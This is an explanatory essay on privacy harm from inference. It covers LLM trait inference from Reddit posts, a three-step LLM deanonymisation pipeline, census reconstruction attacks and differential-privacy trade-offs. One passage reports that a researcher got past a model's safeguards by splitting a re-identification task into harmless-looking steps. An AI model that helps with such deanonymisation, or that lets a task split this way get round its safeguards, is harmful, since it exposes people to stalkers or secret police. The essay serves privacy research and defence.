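Limits on sensors often don't apply to text, because people have already published it. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) repeats the best-known example of inference from text. A Reddit user complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

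In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as age, income, occupation and birthplace. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. The researchers scored only traits that human readers had inferred with some confidence, so the figure doesn't apply to users who reveal little about themselves. Removing names and places with a commercial anonymiser lowered the accuracy but left many traits recoverable, because phrases such as "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, can reveal a location without naming it.

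Guessing a trait is easier than finding a name. Older methods for matching anonymous records needed tidy data, such as film ratings with dates. In February 2026 Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues showed that language models can do it from ordinary writing. Their system works in three steps:

1. A model extracts clues from a pseudonymous account, such as a job, a city or a hobby.
2. A search engine that compares meanings finds the most similar profiles in a large collection.
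3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and either names one or declines to answer.

Researchers tested whether a system using a language model could link Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and match separate halves of Reddit users' histories. In the best case, the system found 68% of the people, and 90% of the matches it gave were right. The best method without a language model found almost nobody at that accuracy.

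For every 1,000 targets, the system would give 680 correct names and about 76 wrong ones. A wrong name could be disastrous if a stalker or a secret police force is using the system. The researchers knew the right answers for Hacker News because those users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the researchers removed the links before the test. People who publish such a link are probably less careful than people with something to hide. Matching also becomes harder as the number of candidates grows, because more of them resemble the target.

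The method also threatens data that its owner has tried to anonymise. Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about AI at work in December 2025, including 125 with scientists. A month later Tianshi Li of Northeastern University used an ordinary model that could search the web to examine 24 of the scientists' interviews, and linked six to specific publications. Li got around the model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps.

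### What the defences buy and cost

Adding noise is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee, and the census shows its benefit and its drawback. Abowd and colleagues applied several methods to the 2010 data and attacked the results using the ideal list of names. The middle column covers the people who stand out on their block.

| Method | Attacker's guesses that were right | Rebuilt records that matched the true ones |
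|---|---|---|
| Tables as published in 2010 | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 97.4% | 91.1% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| Noise used for the 2020 census | 21.8% | 36.6% |
| Guessing from the block's racial mix | 20.2% | |

Even after swapping half the country's households, the attacker was right three times in four, while adding noise made the attack little better than informed guessing. The last column is a crude measure of usefulness, because much of the noise cancels when analysts add blocks together. The match rate was 8% in blocks of fewer than ten people and 76% in blocks of 1,000 or more. *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* explains that the Bureau adds the same amount of noise to every count at a given geographic level, so the noise distorts small counts most. This is a serious problem for anyone studying illness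 in a small minority.

The Bureau could also undo this protection, because the committee that approved the final noise settings in October 2022 could choose weaker ones for the next census.

Pyrgelis and colleagues found the same conflict in the London travel data. One passenger could affect up to 207 of a week's counts, so simple noise at ε = 1 would put every station's hourly figure off by about 207. A cleverer method, which compresses each station's week before adding noise, did much better:

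| Privacy setting | Average error in the counts | Protection against an ordinary attacker | Protection against an attacker who trains on noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 70% | 0.9 | Slightly lower |
| ε = 10 | 3% | 0.45 | 0.2 |

A protection of 1 means the attacker can do no better than guess. The last column shows why operators should test their defences against an attacker who knows the method. At ε = 10 the counts were accurate, but an attacker who copied the noise during training removed more than half of the remaining protection.

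Publishing less helps, but often only a little. When Abowd and colleagues left out two of their 34 sets of tables, the number of people in blocks with a single solution fell from 97 million to 83 million. Those two sets mostly rearranged information from the others, so an office cannot judge a table's risk by looking at that table alone. Publishing counts for a shorter period helped in London, where an attacker scored 0.72 using counts for eight hours on a Saturday.

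Coarser data can make an attack more accurate. When Xu and colleagues replaced masts with whole districts, the share of positions they recovered rose from 73% to 89%, because people's movements between districts are more predictable. However, only 62% of routes were unique in their two main places, down from 95%, and a district locates a person less precisely than a mast does. Using three-hour periods instead of half-hours raised the share of positions recovered to 82% and the share of unique routes to 98%.

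Another approach is to make linking harder. An office can change the groups it reports on between releases. In the London tests, this left an attacker not much better than guessing once groups reached 1,000. Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit bulk downloads, though this doesn't protect text that others have already copied. Staab's team used one model to guess a writer's traits and another to rewrite the text until the guesses failed, which protects people who use it before they post.

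The law can restrict the inference itself. Jennifer Dickey, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a Colorado rule that requires companies to delete sensitive inferences, such as a person's religion deduced from location data, within hours unless the person agrees to their use. California counts inferences used to build a consumer's profile as personal information. But these protections help only people the company can identify, and someone a model describes from a friend's messages may never learn that the inference was made.

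### What a leakage bound leaves out

Information theory can limit what an output reveals, as it did for the camera that sends only a ten-bit count. Armstrong (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN*, applies the same reasoning to future mobile networks. Network managers often inspect traffic to decide how much capacity a service needs. Armstrong, who works at Ericsson, proposes that each service instead declare one of *K* categories, and that the controller allocate capacity from the category alone. If *T* is the content of the traffic, *C* the category and *R* the allocation, then

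$$I(T;R) \le H(C) \le \log_2 K.$$

With eight categories, the allocation reveals at most three bits about the traffic. In data from four operators, using more than about eight categories improved fault detection little or not at all, so the limit hardly weakens the network's monitoring, but it does make the allocation of capacity less precise.

The bound limits the average information per label, so an individual can still be exposed. Armstrong sorted one network's 12,861 cells, the areas that each antenna serves, into 30 categories, of which the largest had 1,498 cells and the smallest had one. The bound for 30 categories is 4.9 bits, but the label of the cell in the smallest category carries log₂ 12,861, or about 13.7 bits, and identifies it completely. Requiring at least 30 cells in every category would cap any one label at about 8.7 bits.

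Repeated declarations also reveal more information over time. A service that makes a fresh choice among eight categories every hour could reveal up to 72 bits in a day. To prevent this, Armstrong proposes that each service keep its original category.

The inequality still holds when an observer has outside data, but the observer can conclude more from the same three bits. Three bits can divide any list of possibilities into eight groups, so an observer who starts with a million possible explanations for a service's traffic is left with about 125,000. Suppose instead that the observer knows from a public register that the only customers near a particular mast are a clinic and a warehouse, and that the warehouse closes at six. A category meant for urgent, highly reliable connections, declared at midnight, then points to the clinic. The bound does not cover information from the register, and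 Armstrong lists such data among the threats that weaken the protection. Basing categories on the capacity needed instead of the type of service would reduce this risk but not remove it.

The controller also receives performance measurements from every cell to check whether services work properly. The bound does not cover these measurements either, and they include the number of active users in each cell, the kind of count Xu and colleagues used to reconstruct people's routes. Armstrong suggests that anyone outside the operator should receive only an alarm for each category, with some alarms randomly flipped. At ε = 1, the flipping leaves the alarm with 46% of its advantage over chance.
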